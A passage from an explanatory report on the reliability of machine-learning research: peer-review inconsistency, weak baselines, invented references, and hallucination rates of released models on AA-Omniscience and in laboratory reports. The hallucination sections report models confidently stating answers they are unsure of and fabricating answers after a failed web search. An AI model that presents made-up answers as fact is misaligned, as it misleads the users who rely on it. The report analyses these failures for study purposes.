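The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, about a quarter. Each would have accepted only about half of the papers the other chose, compared with about 24 percent if it had picked at random. Because few papers were accepted, the estimate of half is imprecise, with a plausible range of 38 to 64 percent. Cortes and Lawrence also estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in review scores reflects opinions that the paper's other reviewers don't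 share.

They then compared the scores with later citations. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which was not significant, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers identify weak papers better than strong ones. The difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations also measure influence, and a paper with a poor baseline can still receive hundreds of them.

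The experiment is only indirectly relevant here because it didn't record whether either committee noticed a missing comparison. If decisions depend partly on which reviewers a paper gets, authors can resubmit a rejected paper without fixing it, and it may still be accepted. A paper with an independent one-in-four chance at each conference would have a 68 percent chance of being accepted within four attempts. Real chances vary with the paper and are not independent, but inconsistent decisions still weaken the pressure to add a comparison that one reviewer asked for. Of the 680 rejected papers, 427 later appeared at other venues, though many may have been improved first.

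### Are reviewers overloaded?

*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that submissions to the main programme grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. It also reports 21,921 technical reviewers for 2025, slightly more than the number of submissions. These figures do not support the conclusion that reviewers now have far more papers each and miss more.

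| | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 1.14 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 21,921 | 0.98 |

Some of the 2025 reviewers may have worked on the conference's smaller tracks, so the second ratio could be somewhat too low. But the figures from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that language-processing conferences share, look similar. Submissions rose from 4,835 to 8,350 between the February rounds of 2024 and 2025, according to data that Sakai and colleagues compiled, while the average reviewer's load rose only from 3.7 papers to 3.9.

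Conferences kept each reviewer's load steady by recruiting more reviewers. NeurIPS had about fifteen times as many reviewers in 2025 as in 2014, and so many are unlikely to be as experienced as the earlier ones. Sakai and colleagues write that the growth has lowered the bar for qualifying as a reviewer. A new reviewer may not know to ask for a comparison with greedy decoding. This is a plausible explanation for how weak baselines get through review, but nobody has checked whether experienced reviewers ask for such comparisons more often.

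Language models may not have changed reviewing much so far. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026 in which different rules on reviewers' use of language models changed scores by only 0.002 points. But some reviewers may have ignored the rules, and an average score doesn't show which experiments a reviewer asked for.

Short-format venues are also growing in number. NeurIPS held 63 workshops in 2025. For December 2026, it accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). These venues often invite unfinished work, so adding more of them creates more room for such work and requires still more reviewers.

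### Invented references

There is better evidence that authors and reviewers miss errors that are easy to check. In January 2026, Sakai and colleagues published a search for invented references that found 295 papers with at least one. Of these, 20 appeared in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.3 to 2.6 percent of all papers. More than half were at one conference, EMNLP 2025.

Reviewers may catch some of these papers. In the reviewing round for ACL 2025, 30 percent of the submissions that authors made public contained a suspicious reference, compared with 18 percent of papers published at the conference and its workshops. But authors made only 16 percent of submissions public, and hand checking confirmed an invented reference in only a tenth of the suspicious published papers. The drop could therefore reflect which authors made their submissions public, or how neatly authors formatted their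 references.

This evidence concerns checking, not baselines, and the two problems need different remedies. Software can look up a title in seconds, but deciding which simple method might explain a gain takes some understanding of the experiment.

### Explanations that don't need bad incentives

Limited computing power is a fair excuse for some omissions. Lipton and Steinhardt mention the 2012 paper that made neural networks the leading approach to recognising images, which combined several techniques without testing each one. Some later proved unnecessary, but the result was so strong and the experiments so expensive that waiting for more tests might not have been worthwhile. In hallucination research, the same excuse applies to not retraining a model as a control, or not having people label thousands of answers. It doesn't apply to leaving out comparisons with answer length or greedy decoding,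 which take less computation than most of the methods in these papers.

Many researchers also inherit a weak comparison in good faith. A team that uses the same dataset, labels and sampling settings as earlier papers can compare its results with theirs, which reviewers usually want, but it also repeats any flaw in the original set-up. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 study of search engines by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that papers kept using the same weak baselines. As a result, a long series of reported improvements produced little overall progress.

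If researchers inherit flaws from earlier work, many papers should share the same few, including papers whose authors gain nothing from them. If researchers instead drop unwelcome comparisons, the missing ones should mostly be those that would have made the new method look worse. The cases in hallucination research fit the first explanation quite well, since word-overlap labels, pooled tasks and sampling baselines each appear in many papers. Incentives may still explain why so few people questioned the shared set-up, because a team that changes it can no longer easily compare its results with earlier work and gets little credit for the change.

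Models and methods also change quickly, so a baseline that is strong when a team starts its experiments can be weak by the time the paper appears. NeurIPS (2026) allows for this in its handbook. Reviewers should not reject a submission for how it compares with work that appeared online after 1 March 2026, though authors should still run such comparisons where feasible. This rule is reasonable for a rival detector published in April, but simple baselines such as answer length don't go out of date in this way.

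### Critics have incentives too

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning conferences should set up a track for refutations and critiques. They say reviewers often don't care about the criticized paper and so see little value in correcting it. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned baseline. He described the error on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the field would not value one. The proposed track would judge critiques by separate standards, include the original authors in the review, and link each critique to the paper it concerns.

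Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, and they have a stake in their proposal for a separate track for critiques, since several of them write refutations. Hallucination research offers some evidence against the need for such a track, since NeurIPS accepted the re-evaluation of contrastive decoding and EMNLP accepted the one on word-overlap labels. However, nobody can count the critiques that reviewers rejected or that researchers never wrote.

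Critics can make the same mistakes as the people they criticise. Schaeffer and colleagues mention researchers who refuted a defence against adversarial attacks, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Re-evaluations of hallucination research also have inflated headline figures, such as the fall of 45.9 percent in *The Illusion of Progress*. A critique that overturns a popular method gets more attention than one that confirms it. A team that adds a greedy baseline and finds that the original gain holds up may not write a paper. If so, the published re-evaluations are a biased sample, in which methods fail more often than they would across the whole field.

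Conferences have started to make room for less exciting results. For 2026, NeurIPS lets authors submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, though the bar is high, according to its handbook. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* site also lists a call for reproducibility. The conference's journal track gives selected journal papers a place at the conference, and 64 of this year's 88 papers come from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (NeurIPS, 2026). That journal invites reproducibility studies but also publishes other work, so the 64 papers are not necessarily replications.

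A negative-results category helps authors publish findings they already have, but it doesn't stop them from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, as do Bell and Kampman. In this format, reviewers judge the question and the planned experiments before anyone runs them, and the venue publishes the paper whatever the outcome. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that the format suits exploratory work poorly, because researchers often can't say in advance which settings they will need. It suits re-evaluations much better, since the method, the dataset and the missing baseline are all known at the start. The critics and the original authors could agree on the settings before either side saw the results.

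## Whether released models hallucinate less

Released models may have improved even if many published methods achieve less than their papers report. On the best-known test that counts wrong answers and refusals separately, these models have improved a great deal since late 2025. But the gains are uneven, and companies disclose little about what caused them.

### Current hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of difficult factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs it without web search and publishes three numbers for each model:

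- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining a question costs nothing.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, although only one in nine of its answers is wrong.

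On the autumn 2026 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54) and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68 percent) and a net score of 46. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures, with some rounding error.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
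| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also makes nearly five times as many mistakes. Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. That rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that knows few of the answers can also have a low rate. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the previous version of the test, the lowest rate was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that is unlikely to know many of the answers.

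### Comparing generations on the same test

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. That change alone lowers most models' scores, so only scores from the same version can be compared fairly. The table uses version 1 figures from three successive Artificial Analysis leaderboards. The last column is accuracy minus net score.

| Model | Correct | Net score | Wrong |
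|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% or less | 43 | 22% or less |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% |

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was outside the top three, so it was at most 65 percent. Its rate of wrong answers was therefore at least 15 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting.

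Changes in how often models answer don't explain all of this progress. Fable 5.1 made about as many mistakes as Gemini 3.1 Pro but answered 12 percentage points more of the questions correctly. That meets the test Yona and colleagues proposed, which is more correct answers at the same error rate, although the two models come from different companies. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

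There is little sign that developers trained their models on the benchmark's published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the models did no better on the public ones.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second in accuracy on version 1.1, behind Claude Fable 5.2. But its hallucination rate is 59 percent, up from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

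GPT-6.2 Astra could have a higher rate and still give fewer wrong answers. Suppose GPT-6 Astra got 60 percent of the questions right. It would answer half of the other 40 percent wrong, or 20 percent of the total. GPT-6.2 Astra would give fewer wrong answers if it got more than 66 percent of the questions right, because 59 percent of the remaining 34 percent is also about 20 percent of the total. The higher rate does show that the newer model is less likely to decline when it can't give the right answer.

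### What the laboratories report

The companies' own tests also show mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. In this test, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that the conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

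OpenAI's choice of conversations may also favour the new model. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test concentrates on that model's weaknesses, and another model that was no better overall would probably still beat it. A fairer test would also include unflagged conversations. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. However, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that outside evaluators also saw a significant reduction in hallucinations, though no major advance in the model overall.

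Anthropic's results vary by model. It describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. Anthropic found that the newer model gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and that its net score was slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 seems to have moved along the trade-off between answering and declining.

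A model can also have a low overall error rate but be wrong in a large share of the answers it gives. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in 12 languages built from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1 percent of questions and unsure on 55.2 percent. It therefore gave a definite answer to about 45 percent of the questions, and roughly a quarter of those answers were wrong.

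### When the model can search the web

Many people use these models with web search, which AA-Omniscience leaves out. Search could prevent many errors about obscure facts, but it could also introduce new ones if the model misreads a page or relies on an inaccurate one. The cleanest way to measure the effect of search would be to give one model the same questions with and without it, and count the correct, wrong and declined answers each time.

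OpenAI runs a narrower test of whether a model tells the user when a task needs search but the search tool isn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Some of that gain may since have disappeared. According to 极客公园, OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows made-up answers after a search failure rising from 7.58 to 23 percent when developers call the model directly. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so ChatGPT users may see lower rates.

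### Why scoring might encourage guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two steps. A model that learns to imitate text will produce false statements wherever it can't distinguish them from true ones, much as a classifier misclassifies cases it can't tell apart. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in such cases, but developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing, so the models keep guessing.

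Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. If p is 20 percent and wrong answers cost nothing, a guess is worth 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2. Answering pays only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 75 percent for a penalty of 3.

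The penalty can also change which model ranks first. The last two columns show scores under each penalty for the answers that Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 gave on AA-Omniscience v1.1.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a 20% guess | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% | 45 | 2 |

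Gemini takes the lead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. The bottom row puts Fable at a disadvantage, because it might have declined more questions if its instructions had mentioned a penalty of 3. A benchmark that changes its penalty should state the new one in the model's instructions.

### Objections to the argument

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in answers of which only 20 percent are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model's confidence implies an average gain of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points per answer, so it answers, but its actual average is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers need not come from random guessing, since models also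 repeat common human misconceptions. New scoring would do little about those errors unless it also led developers to improve the model's confidence estimates.

Some errors do fit the argument. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Better incentives might lead such a model to express its uncertainty to the user.

The link between benchmarks and training is also less certain than the arithmetic. Developers choose their own training rewards, and a company could reward admissions of ignorance even if every public leaderboard ignored them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests the part of the argument about rewards by giving models credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of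 performance, particularly in larger models, and changing the amount of credit changed how much accuracy the models traded for fewer wrong answers. These results show that rewards affect guessing, but they don't show that leaderboards determine the rewards companies use.

OpenAI's own models fit awkwardly with the theory that hallucination is mainly a problem of awareness. Three of the four researchers who argued for it worked at OpenAI in 2025, yet GPT-5.5, released later, still answered 37 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly.

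### Have benchmarks changed?

Kalai and colleagues asked the field to change how existing benchmarks score answers, because they expected extra hallucination tests to have little effect while accuracy dominated the leaderboards. AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months later, is an extra test, but it also became part of a prominent general ranking. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists it among the nine evaluations in version 4.1.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, so a developer who wants a high overall rank has some reason to try to score well on it.

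A legal benchmark on the same site, Harvey LAB-AA, comes closer to the original proposal. Version 1.1 checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This is stricter than deducting a few points, and it suits legal work because one invented precedent can ruin a brief.

These changes are partial. AA-Omniscience gives no extra credit for expressing degrees of doubt, so "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" counts as an attempt, just as a flat statement of X does. Companies can also still advertise accuracy alone. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on its release but fifteenth for avoiding hallucinations.

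### What caused the improvement

The models answer AA-Omniscience questions without search, so retrieval can't explain the gains. Increased model size could plausibly explain the higher accuracy, since larger models can store more facts. Artificial Analysis suggested this for Grok 4, which had the highest accuracy in November 2025. Elon Musk said Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters.

Size is less likely to explain the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy hardly changed, while wrong answers fell from 40 to 22 percent of all questions, so the newer model must have replaced many wrong answers with refusals or partial answers. Training to abstain, better confidence estimates, or a change in the model's instructions could produce that result.

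Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes in a leading model. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. In the hallucination section of its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits no particular technique and doesn't mention contrastive decoding, activation steering or sparse autoencoders. Companies may use these methods without saying so, but the improvement in released models is not evidence that the methods work.

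OpenAI does use one control like those in the re-evaluations. It adjusts scores on HealthBench, its test of health advice, for answer length, because longer answers tend to score higher. On the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 33.1 to 32.7 after the adjustment. Before it, Terra leads by 34.3 to 31.1.

### Small open models and large closed ones

Most of the re-evaluations in earlier sections used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. These models are cheap to run, and researchers can read their activations, which companies don't let outsiders do with models like Claude or GPT-6. New work still uses small models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which looks for the internal mechanism that makes a model answer instead of abstaining, reports results for ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

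Results from such models may not carry over even to others of the same size. In that paper, one intervention cut the measured error rate from 38.0 to 14.7 percent in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 43.3 to 40.9 percent in a Gemma model of about the same size. Predicting the effect on a model many times larger, with different training, would be risky.

Leading models also produce answers differently. According to 极客公园, developers can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6.2 when they call it directly. Such a model may settle on an answer in its hidden reasoning before it writes the answer's first word, so first-token confidence could be much less informative than it was in Gabriel and Wang's tests.

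Outsiders can still run several of the simple comparisons on closed models. They need only the model's text output to measure answer length, rephrase questions and count refusals. Linear probes and steering controls require access to activations, so for the strongest models only the companies, or researchers they grant access, can run them.
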